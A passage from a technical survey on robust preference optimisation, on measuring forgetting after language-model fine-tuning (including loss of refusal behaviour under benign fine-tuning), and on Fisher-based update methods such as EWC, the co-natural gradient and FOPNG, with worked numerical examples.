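| RTO | 87.80 | 60.60 | 37.84 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 88.41 | 69.00 | 39.96 |
| DRTO, KL | 85.37 | 70.20 | 40.54 |

The KL version of DRTO scored 2.7 points higher than RTO on LiveCodeBench, but supervised fine-tuning alone matched the KL version's score. The chi-squared version's lead over RTO on HumanEval was one problem out of 164. On MBPP, DRTO mostly recovered what RTO lost relative to supervised fine-tuning.

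### Choosing a prompt for the worst case

Developers who can't retrain a model can still apply the worst-case idea to its instructions. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) extends a method that searches for prompts automatically. The method feeds a short list of numbers into an open model, Vicuna, which turns it into a written instruction. ChatGPT follows that instruction on 20 validation examples and receives a score. A statistical model then predicts which untried lists might score well, and this guides what the search tries next. The original method looks for the best expected score on one task. Li's version works on two tasks at a time and lets an adversary shift weight, within a limit, towards the task with the lower predicted score.

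The abstract reports that accuracy on rewriting informal sentences as formal ones rose from 61.3% to about 85–90% under shift, but the full results, which cover 32 tasks, show a rise from 63% to 68% on formality. The larger figure is hard to trust because the summary table for the shifted tests omits most baseline scores. Average accuracy over the 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%; 18 tasks improved, 8 were unchanged and 6 got worse. Translation from English improved most consistently, from 86.7% to 98.0% on average over three languages.

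The lowest scores matter most for a worst-case method, though, and these did not improve. The worst task scored 15% with either method, and the average of the six lowest scores went from 29.7% to 29.0%. The score for counting objects fell from 48% to 38%, and the score for sorting items into categories fell from 35% to 28%. Li suggests mixing the robust and ordinary scores late in the search to limit such losses.

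### Average quality and minority preferences

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that robust DPO protects only against the shifts its uncertainty set represents, can lower average quality, and may learn from labels that are systematically wrong. The experiments support the last two points better than the first. Too large a radius lowered ranking accuracy on both clean and corrupted data, and KLDPO did worse when the wrong response was labeled the winner. But TPO's prompt part improved accuracy under shifts it does not represent, so the uncertainty set is a poor predictor of what a method will improve.

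Researchers have mostly responded by narrowing what the adversary may do. *DPO-PRO* describes earlier robust methods as often too conservative and requiring too much computation, and considers only uncertainty about which answer people prefer. Jian and Yang's separate limits serve a similar purpose, since a developer who trusts the labels can set the limit for labels to zero.

Minority preferences are harder to protect. Suppose 90% of judges prefer practical advice for the stressed worker and 10% prefer sympathy. Ordinary DPO learns a margin of log 9, or 2.2, in favour of practical advice. A KL ball of radius 0.51 around these preferences includes an even split, and the best response to that worst case is a margin of zero. The relative probability of the two answers is then the same as before preference training. The majority loses its preferred answer, and the minority benefits only as far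 as the original model already offered sympathy.

The underlying conflict is that one model gives the same answer to people who want different things. Information about the user can resolve this conflict in a way that reweighting the data cannot. Group-based training can help only if its groups match the people who disagree. TPO's groups were clusters of similar texts, which may explain why the group part alone achieved so little. Xu and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, tested preference shifts created by changing a reward formula, so their results provide little evidence about how robust training would affect real groups of users who disagree.

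## How forgetting is measured after fine-tuning

To measure forgetting, researchers compare a model's scores on old material before and after an update. After several updates, there are several earlier scores to compare with, and the choice affects how much forgetting is measured. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests the model on every task each time it finishes training on one, which gives a table of scores like the invented one below.

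| After training on | Task A (%) | Task B (%) | Task C (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 90 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, (60 + 65 + 90)/3 = 71.7%. *Backward transfer* is the average, over the earlier tasks, of the final score minus the score right after the model trained on that task. The difference is 60 − 80 = −20 points for A and 65 − 75 = −10 points for B, so backward transfer is −15 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the average score on earlier tasks.

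Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define *forgetting* as a task's best earlier score minus its final score. In this example, forgetting is 85 − 60 = 25 points for A and 75 − 65 = 10 points for B, an average of 17.5. This differs from backward transfer because training on B raised A's score from 80% to 85%, and forgetting includes the later loss of that gain. Shi and colleagues treat backward transfer as forgetting with the sign reversed, which is exact only if every task's score peaks right after its own training.

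A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, so a forgetting score should be read alongside a measure of learning. Chaudhry and colleagues use *intransigence*, which is the difference in accuracy on the newest task between a reference model trained on all the data at once and the model trained in sequence. If the reference model scored 94% on the newest task and the sequentially trained model scored 90%, intransigence would be 4 points.

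### What averages hide

Average accuracy can fall only modestly while forgetting gets much worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 sets of rotated handwritten digits, one after another. With one pass through each set, average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, average accuracy was 43% and backward transfer was −40 points. Forgetting grew fivefold, but the average fell by only 10 points because the network also learned each new set better, raising its accuracy right after training on a set from about 61% to 81%.

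Forgetting can also be uneven within a task. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) examines image classifiers that replay some old examples while learning new classes. The gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged more than 55 percentage points.

Averages are especially misleading for factual knowledge, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers question by question. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before an update and 70 afterwards, but 10 answers are newly wrong and 10 newly right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but forgetting and backward transfer are both 10%. In this study, backward transfer means the share of answers that are newly right.

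Some of these changes may come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, a random pick is wrong three times in four, so 30 wrong answers imply 40 guesses, 10 of them lucky. The model therefore knew 60 answers. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

[(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

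Multiplying the share of lucky guesses by the error rate after the update gives 3%. Subtracting this leaves 7% forgotten, and the same correction leaves 7% gained.

This correction is probably too small. It treats lucky guesses as no more likely than other correct answers to become wrong after the update. But a model that didn't know an answer before the update usually won't know it afterwards, and a new guess would be wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. Even if the model's knowledge hadn't changed, new guesses would turn 7.5 of the 10 lucky answers into errors, and the corrected forgetting rate would still be 4.5%.

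In practice, the error seems to be smaller, perhaps because models tend to repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues think the last round of training barely changed Intellect-2, and its measured rates are 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained. They found the same overall trends when they counted only the questions on which two runs of the same model agreed.

### What different kinds of post-training lost

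Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. The table gives some of their totals as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Starting model | Further training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
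| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (OpenMath2) | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pretraining on mathematics | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Small set of reasoning examples (s1.1) | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Large mixed reasoning set (OpenThinker3) | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
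| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Large code reasoning set (Nemotron) | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The first row is a real case of the 70% example. Llama 3.1 answered 54.5% of the questions correctly before instruction tuning and 55.1% after, but it now missed about a fifth of those it had originally got right.

Training on narrow data caused the most forgetting. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge, whereas the same starting model lost about a sixth when trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. (The paper lists OpenMath2 among models trained from chat models, but its "before" scores are identical to those of the base Llama 3.1.) Similarly, the Nemotron model forgot twice as much as OpenThinker3, which was trained on a broader mix of data.

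The losses also varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 newly failed 25.3% of the questions in the "culture" category and newly answered only 3.9% correctly. In mathematics, it newly failed 7.3% and newly answered 19.3% correctly. But the culture category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence about broader cultural knowledge.

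Larger models usually forgot less. With the s1.1 data, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. One exception was instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 models, where forgetting in the "knowledge" category rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 23.4% at 14 billion.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, because the released models they compared also differ in size, starting point and data. Controlled experiments, covered in a later section, better test both this equivalence and whether KL divergence predicts forgetting.

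### TRACE and general test suites

Benchmarks designed to study forgetting tend to produce larger drops in performance than the usual post-training recipes. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each. The tasks were answering science questions, classifying central bank statements, summarising council meetings, detecting opinions in Chinese posts, simplifying German news, completing Python code and solving two kinds of arithmetic problem. Wang and colleagues then reran general tests that were not part of the sequence. The table gives the scores of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

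| Test | Before | After TRACE | After TRACE with replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| Average | 47.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |

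The average fell by only 2.6 points, although the model lost almost all of its ability on GSM8K. In the replay column, replaying a tenth of the earlier data along with some general instructions raised backward transfer on the eight tasks from −8.3 to +2.6. By that measure the model forgot nothing, but its GSM8K score was no better. Backward transfer covers only the tasks in the sequence, so it cannot detect the loss of other abilities the model had before.

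TRACE's formula for backward transfer divides by the number of all tasks instead of the number of earlier ones, which would turn the −15 in the first example into −10. The paper also gives two different GSM8K scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 before training, 28.8% in the abstract and 43.1% in the results table, though both put the score after training at about 2%.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *SAE-FD* (2026) tests on 500 examples per task, compared with 2,000 in the original, and mixes exact-match accuracy on some tasks with text similarity on code. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) reports average performance and backward transfer but no separate forgetting score, so its results would not show a temporary gain like task A's in the first table.

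The collapse in mathematics scores may be mostly due to the model no longer writing out its steps. The answers in TRACE's two arithmetic tasks are bare numbers, and GSM8K problems are much easier for a model that writes out its steps. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning scores rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. When they added reasoning steps written by GPT-4 to the training answers, the model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than after ordinary sequential training. They note that this version also needs fewer examples and training steps, which would itself limit forgetting.

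### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge it needs. It was also unclear whether the early networks that quickly relearned old material had really lost it. If a model has only lost access to a fact, a better prompt or brief retraining may bring it back, whereas the developer has to teach the model again if the fact is gone.

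The prompt alone can make a large difference to how much forgetting is measured. Harmon and colleagues first tested models specialised in code with the prompts they used for chat models, and found what looked like heavy forgetting. When asked who was president of the United States, a model might answer and then continue with code, so the scoring program couldn't find the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting. They also used a second model to extract answers, which reduced the most extreme results but left the overall trends unchanged.

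Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a more direct test with invented facts. They pretrained a new model on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained it to answer questions about those people until it was almost always right, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that final stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

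To test whether the model still held the facts after its accuracy fell, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so it could restore the model's ability to answer but not the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% for the model at the end of it. They call this *spurious forgetting*. In their account, the first steps on new data undo the "task alignment" that lets a model apply its knowledge to a task.

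This is strong evidence that a drop of 90 points can happen with almost no loss of stored facts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The model was trained on its facts over 80,000 steps of pretraining, far more thoroughly than a real model is trained on most facts, and the new facts didn't overlap with the old ones. The test is harder to apply to skills. If retraining on half of a set of arithmetic problems restores accuracy on the other half, the model may have kept the skill or learned it again. Distinguishing the two would require giving the same retraining to a control model that never had the skill.

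When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight TRACE tasks, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered while the model trained on a different task. Training on the different task is unlikely to have retaught the model the earlier one, so the model had probably kept the ability even when its accuracy was zero.

They also found that the early damage came largely from changes to the model's bottom layers, which are closest to the input. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the original biographies from 11% to 44% without using any old data. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Freezing can hurt performance when the new material is unfamiliar. In a test where the model had to learn corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing three layers throughout lowered it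 to 54%.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that task alignment is fragile because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning changes how an answer begins, the rest may go wrong even though the model's internal representations are intact. The paper recommends training that maintains alignment over roughly the first 10 to 20 tokens.

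### Accidental loss of safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data is harmless. The usual test sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and has another model judge the answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) does this with the HEx-PHI benchmark and reports the share of unsafe answers. Because that share is close to zero before fine-tuning, almost all of any increase comes from requests the model used to handle safely, so the average captures nearly all of the forgetting. The test should also include harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

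Early results disagreed on whether harmless fine-tuning data weakens safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless datasets did weaken it, though less than harmful data did. That year, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 178 requests for hateful content from before and after training on TRACE, and it rated most pairs as ties. TRACE's narrow tasks may do less damage than general instructions. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues that links the damage to instruction-style data rather than task-style data. Other work it cites attributes the damage to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, or to unusual examples in general.

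The style of the data can't be the whole explanation, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after fine-tuning only on GSM8K's school mathematics. The loss of safety was again smaller than after training on harmful data. These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so limiting an update in this way doesn't reliably protect refusals.

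Harmon and colleagues report exact amounts of forgetting, but for a different kind of test. Their safety category consists of multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, common misconceptions and safety. Forgetting in this category was 0.9% for Intellect-2, between 2.8% and 7.5% for models trained on small reasoning datasets, and 14.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It was 19.5% for OpenMath2, but that model was apparently compared with a base model, which had no safety training to lose. A model can choose the right answer to an ethics question and still comply with a harmful request, so the change in refusals may be larger or smaller than these figures.

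The dispute over whether fine-tuning removes knowledge or only access to it extends to how models handle harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports that, after harmless fine-tuning, a linear classifier can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations, even though the model refuses less often. It cites a 2026 study by Roh and colleagues with a similar result for models that process audio. However, Roh and colleagues assert that in text models, fine-tuning overwrites both the recognition of harm and the refusal.

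*When Safety Routing Breaks* also argues that the damage is recoverable, because fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. The classifier results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Harmful requests tend to involve particular topics, and a classifier that detects those topics would succeed even if the model no longer treated the requests as harmful. A stronger test, modeled on the biography experiment, would briefly retrain the model to refuse some kinds of harmful request, then check whether it also refuses kinds left out of the retraining.

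## The mathematics of updates that protect earlier tasks

A model forgets less if its updates avoid the directions that matter for old tasks. Most methods for estimating those directions rely on the *Fisher information matrix*. The estimate usually requires some old data, but the developer doesn't have to replay that data during training.

### How the Fisher matrix measures a step

Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to output y for input x. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm:

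s(x, y) = ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

Each entry of the score shows how fast the log-probability of y rises as one parameter increases. The Fisher matrix is

F = average of s(x, y) s(x, y)ᵀ

where the inputs x come from the data and the outputs y from the model's own distribution. With d parameters, F has d rows and d columns.

F determines how much a small step v changes the outputs. To second order,

log p_{θ+v}(y | x) ≈ log p_θ(y | x) + sᵀv + ½ vᵀHv

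where H contains the second derivatives of log p_θ(y | x). The KL divergence from the old outputs to the new ones is the average of log p_θ − log p_{θ+v} over outputs of the old model, so

KL ≈ −(average of s)ᵀv − ½ vᵀ(average of H)v

The average score is zero. Multiplying s by the probability p_θ gives ∇p_θ, and the sum of ∇p_θ over all outputs is the gradient of 1. The matrix H equals ∇²p_θ/p_θ − ssᵀ, and its first part averages to zero for the same reason. The average of H is therefore −F, and

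KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+v}) ≈ ½ vᵀFv

For example, suppose a yes/no model has one parameter, θ, and the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Its Fisher value is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. Increasing θ by 0.2 from that point raises p to 0.55. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0050 for this step, and the exact value is 0.00499.

A small KL divergence on old inputs means the model's behaviour on them has barely changed, which is not quite the same as a small rise in loss. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that F matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, so ½ vᵀFv also estimates forgetting there. A language model has usually not reached a minimum of its old loss, so a small step can lower that loss as well as raise it. Penalising ½ vᵀFv discourages both kinds of step, so it protects the model's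 old mistakes along with its correct answers.

### Approximations for large networks

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Fisher matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The *diagonal* approximation keeps only 8 billion of them, one per parameter, which take about 32 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Each entry is the average squared derivative with respect to its parameter, and inverting this diagonal matrix only requires inverting each entry.

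*Kronecker-factored* approximations (KFAC) keep some of the interactions between weights. In a layer that multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is an entry of a times an entry of b, the gradient at the layer's output. KFAC assumes that products of entries of a vary independently of products of entries of b, so it can build the layer's part of F from two small matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and bbᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these have 34 million entries together, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in the full block. The usual version ignores interactions between layers. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) uses a refinement called EKFAC, which computes the eigenvectors of the two small matrices and estimates a diagonal approximation of F along the axes they define.

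Developers must also choose which outputs to average over. An exact average needs a separate gradient for every possible output, which is practical for ten image classes but not for whole texts. Drawing one output per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate. The *empirical Fisher* instead uses the output recorded in the data, and it can differ from the true Fisher. If a yes/no model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, its true Fisher value is 0.09. An example labelled "yes" contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the empirical version, and one labelled "no" contributes 0.9² = 0.81. If 90% of the labels are "yes", these average to 0.09, but if every label is "yes", the result is 0.01, one ninth of the true value.

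Many programs use an even rougher version, which squares the summed gradient of a whole mini-batch. Gradients of 3 and −3 then cancel to zero, although their squares average 9. Van de Ven (2025) writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that this is probably the most common version, because PyTorch makes it awkward to get gradients for individual examples. Researchers rarely report which version they used, and a penalty strength tuned for one version can be far too weak or strong for another. Van de Ven recommends computing the exact version on fewer examples when resources are limited.

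That advice is hard to follow for text generation. Michel uses the diagonal empirical Fisher with 1,000 examples, partly because averaging over all possible output sentences is intractable. *MixSD* (2026) makes the same approximation for language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 979 examples from five general benchmarks.

### The natural gradient

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss. Ordinary gradient descent chooses the step v that minimises

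gᵀv + ‖v‖²/(2η)

The first term is the expected change in loss, and the second penalises long steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = −ηg, where η is the learning rate.

Measuring a step by its length makes the result depend on arbitrary units. If a developer rewrote a program so that it stored ten times a parameter's value, gradient descent would move the original parameter only a hundredth as far. The *natural gradient*, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in the 1990s, measures a step by how much it changes the model's outputs on the new task. Replacing ‖v‖² with vᵀF_new v gives

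v = −η F_new⁻¹ g

This step doesn't depend on the units. It moves further in directions that barely affect the outputs, and updating this way often takes fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent.

The natural gradient doesn't protect old tasks, because it uses only the new task's Fisher matrix. Suppose a model has two parameters, the old task's Fisher matrix is F_old = diag(100, 1), and the new gradient is (1, 1). The old outputs are then much more sensitive to the first parameter. A plain step with a learning rate of 0.1 is (−0.1, −0.1). It should lower the new loss by 0.2, and its cost to the old task is

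½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.505

If F_new is diag(4, 1), a natural-gradient step with the same expected progress raises the old task's loss by only 0.093. If F_new is diag(1, 4), the loss rises by 1.28, more than twice as much as with the plain step. The natural gradient's effect on the old task depends on whether the two tasks are sensitive to the same parameters.

### Elastic weight consolidation

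Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds a penalty for moving parameters that matter to the old task. They derive it from Bayes' rule. If the old and new data are independent given the parameters, then

log p(θ | all data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the new task's loss. The second contains everything the old data implies about the parameters, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. EWC approximates p(θ | old data) by a bell curve centred on the old parameters θ_old, with a width for each parameter that shrinks as its Fisher value grows. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so training minimises

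L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × [F₁(θ₁ − θ_old,₁)² + … + F_d(θ_d − θ_old,d)²]

where λ sets the importance of the old task. With λ = 1, the penalty is the diagonal estimate of the KL divergence between the old model and the current one. EWC therefore limits the total distance travelled, not the cost of each step.

The EWC penalty adds λF_i(θ_i − θ_old,i) to the gradient for parameter i. At the start of training every difference is zero, so EWC's first step is the same as the plain one and raises the earlier task's loss by 0.505 in the example.

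The second step can be worse. Suppose λ is 1 and the new task's gradient stays at (1, 1). After the first step, the total gradient for the first parameter is 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves that parameter from −0.1 to +0.8, eight times as far from its old value, and later steps swing even more widely. Plain gradient descent is stable here only with a learning rate below 0.02.

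At a learning rate of 0.01, the first parameter reaches its resting point of −0.01 in one step, while the second moves 1% of its remaining distance to −1 at each step. At the resting point (−0.01, −1), the old task's loss has again risen by 0.505, but the new task's loss has fallen by 1.01 instead of 0.2. EWC thus settles at a sensible point in this example, but a strong penalty on a few parameters slows learning in all the others.

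### The co-natural gradient

EWC's resting point lies in the direction −F_old⁻¹g. Michel's *co-natural gradient* moves in that direction from the first step. It adds the old task's KL divergence to the problem that defines gradient descent:

minimise over v: gᵀv + (μ/2)‖v‖² + ν × KL_old

where μ and ν set the weight of the two penalties. Substituting ½ vᵀF_old v for KL_old and setting the derivative to zero gives

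g + μv + νF_old v = 0

and therefore

v = −η (F_old + αI)⁻¹ g

with η = 1/ν and α = μ/ν. The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *damping* α controls the strength of the protection. With α = 0 the step depends fully on the old Fisher matrix, and with a very large α its direction is that of ordinary gradient descent.

Without damping, the direction in the example is −(1/100, 1/1) = −(0.01, 1). Scaled to the same expected progress as the plain step, 0.2, it becomes (−0.002, −0.198) and costs

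½ × (100 × 0.00198² + 0.198²) = 0.020

No other step makes the same first-order progress with less harm to earlier tasks under this quadratic estimate. Every step in the table has an expected progress of 0.2.

| Update | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter | Cost to old task (KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0.505 |
| Natural gradient, F_new = diag(4, 1) | −0.040 | −0.160 | 0.093 |
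| Natural gradient, F_new = diag(1, 4) | −0.160 | −0.040 | 1.281 |
| Co-natural, damping 100 | −0.067 | −0.133 | 0.234 |
| Co-natural, damping 10 | −0.018 | −0.182 | 0.033 |
| Co-natural, no damping | −0.002 | −0.198 | 0.020 |

Inverting F_old can produce enormous steps. If the second parameter's Fisher value were 0.0001 instead of 1, the undamped direction would be −(0.01, 10,000). Michel therefore rescales each step to the length of the original gradient. With the original value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the rescaled step is about (−0.001, −0.141), which makes 71% of the plain step's progress with a fiftieth of its penalty under F_old.

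Two Bayesian methods from 2018 had already used similar updates, as Michel acknowledges. Michel's version adds the damping and works with other training objectives. *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning* (2026) uses the same general idea and contrasts it with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients to speed up learning rather than to protect earlier knowledge.

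The co-natural gradient changes the path a model takes during training but not the points where training can stop, because multiplying g by an invertible matrix gives zero only where g is zero. On a convex objective, where every long run ends in the same place, the co-natural gradient therefore gives no lasting protection. Michel argues that in a neural network, a path that changes old behaviour slowly tends to reach a minimum that also works well for the old task. Early stopping helps for a similar reason.

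EWC changes the destination, so the two methods can complement each other. Applying the undamped co-natural rescaling to EWC's full gradient, with λ = 1, gives

F_old⁻¹g + (θ − θ_old)

In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step now moves both parameters 10% of the remaining distance to EWC's resting point, (−0.01, −1). The model still stops there but no longer overshoots.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

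*Orthogonal gradient descent* forbids certain directions instead of making movement in them expensive. If an old output f has gradient u with respect to the parameters, a small step v changes f by about uᵀv. The change is zero to first order whenever v is at right angles to u. As Yadav and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. After each task, compute the gradient of the model's output for the correct class on some training examples.
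2. Remove from each gradient whatever overlaps with those already stored, then store the rest.
3. On the next task, subtract from every new gradient its projection onto each stored direction, and take the step with what is left.

With a stored gradient of (1, 0) and a new gradient of (1, 1), removing the component along the stored gradient leaves the direction (0, 1). A step of (0, −0.2) has an expected progress of 0.2 and raises the old task's loss by 0.020, almost the same as the undamped co-natural step.

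The two methods are closely related because F is the average of ssᵀ, so vᵀFv is the average of (sᵀv)². A step at right angles to every score would therefore incur no penalty to second order. In practice, the projection method stores only a few gradients and leaves all other directions unprotected. The penalty of 0.020 above comes from old outputs that depend on the second parameter, which the stored gradient doesn't cover. Storing more gradients protects more directions but eventually leaves none for learning. Even one stored gradient can block learning. If the one in the example were (1, 1), the projection would remove the new gradient completely.

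Storage is also a problem for language models, because each stored gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit precision takes 16 gigabytes, so storing 80 gradients per task would take 1.28 terabytes for each task.

Yadav and colleagues combine this projection with the natural gradient by multiplying both the new gradient and the stored ones by an inverse Fisher matrix, then applying the ordinary projection. In their tests, this caused much more forgetting than orthogonal gradient descent without the Fisher matrix.

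Projecting gradients after multiplying them by the inverse Fisher matrix can change the old output and raise the new task's loss. Suppose the Fisher matrix is diag(4, 1), the old output's gradient is (4, 2) and the new task's gradient is (1, 1). The multiplication turns the old gradient into (1, 2) and the new one into (0.25, 1). Subtracting the new gradient's projection onto (1, 2) leaves (−0.2, 0.1), so the parameters move along (0.2, −0.1). This step changes the old output, because its dot product with (4, 2) is 0.6, and raises the new task's loss, because its dot product with (1, 1) is 0.1. The example contradicts a lemma in *ONG* that the update is always a descent direction. A step at right angles to the transformed old gradient can still change the old output, so the projection has to use the Fisher matrix to define right angles.

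### FOPNG

Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, put both requirements into one problem. Their method, FOPNG, chooses a direction v that solves

maximise gᵀv subject to vᵀF_new v ≤ ε² and GᵀF_old v = 0

and moves the parameters along −v. The columns of G are stored gradients from old tasks. The limit ε bounds the change in the model's outputs on the new task. The second constraint makes v *Fisher-orthogonal* to the stored gradients, which means at right angles to them after multiplication by F_old.

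Without that constraint, the solution would be the natural gradient F_new⁻¹g, up to scale. The constraint adds a correction:

v ∝ F_new⁻¹(g − F_old G a)

The coefficients a must make GᵀF_old v zero. Substituting v and solving gives

a = (GᵀF_old F_new⁻¹ F_old G)⁻¹ GᵀF_old F_new⁻¹ g

In this example, F_new is diag(4, 1), F_old and g are the same as before, and the only stored gradient is (1, 0). Then F_old G is (100, 0). The expression in brackets is 100²/4 = 2,500 and the rest of the formula for a is 100/4 = 25, so a = 25/2,500 = 0.01. Subtracting 0.01 × (100, 0) from g leaves (0, 1). Multiplying by F_new⁻¹ doesn't change this, so the direction is (0, 1), which satisfies the constraint.

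The formula in the paper's main theorem agrees with this result, but the proof in its appendix omits the last F_new⁻¹ from the expression for a. In the example, a then becomes 100/2,500 = 0.04, and subtracting 0.04 × (100, 0) from g leaves (−3, 1). Multiplying by F_new⁻¹ gives (−0.75, 1), which is not Fisher-orthogonal to the stored gradient.

The mistake is in the proof's objective, which is to find the allowed direction closest to the raw gradient g instead of the one closest to the natural gradient F_new⁻¹g. With that change, the same steps lead to the correct formula.

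The difference matters to anyone implementing the method. Scaled to an expected progress of 0.2, the appendix's direction moves the first parameter by 0.6, and its estimated harm to the old task is 18.3, compared with 0.020 for the correct direction. The quadratic estimate is unreliable for a step this large, but the step is clearly harmful. The paper's algorithm refers to the theorem's formula, so the experiments probably used the correct version.

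Fisher-orthogonality protects earlier tasks differently from ordinary orthogonality. Suppose the stored gradient is (1, 1). Ordinary orthogonality permits the step (−0.1, 0.1), which leaves the stored output unchanged to first order, but the harm to the old task as a whole is 0.505. Fisher-orthogonality permits (−0.001, 0.1), which reduces that harm to 0.005 but changes the stored output by 0.099. Garg and colleagues describe their constraint as avoiding changes to old outputs. More precisely, it steers the update away from directions that overlap with the stored gradients and strongly affect the old task, without holding any particular output fixed.

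### More than two tasks

When training on a third task, EWC can use a separate penalty for each earlier task or combine them into one, since a sum of quadratic penalties is also quadratic. Taken literally, the Bayesian derivation gives a single penalty centred on the latest parameters, with the Fisher matrices of the earlier tasks added together. A separate penalty centred on the first task's parameters would count that task twice, because it already influenced the parameters learned for the second.

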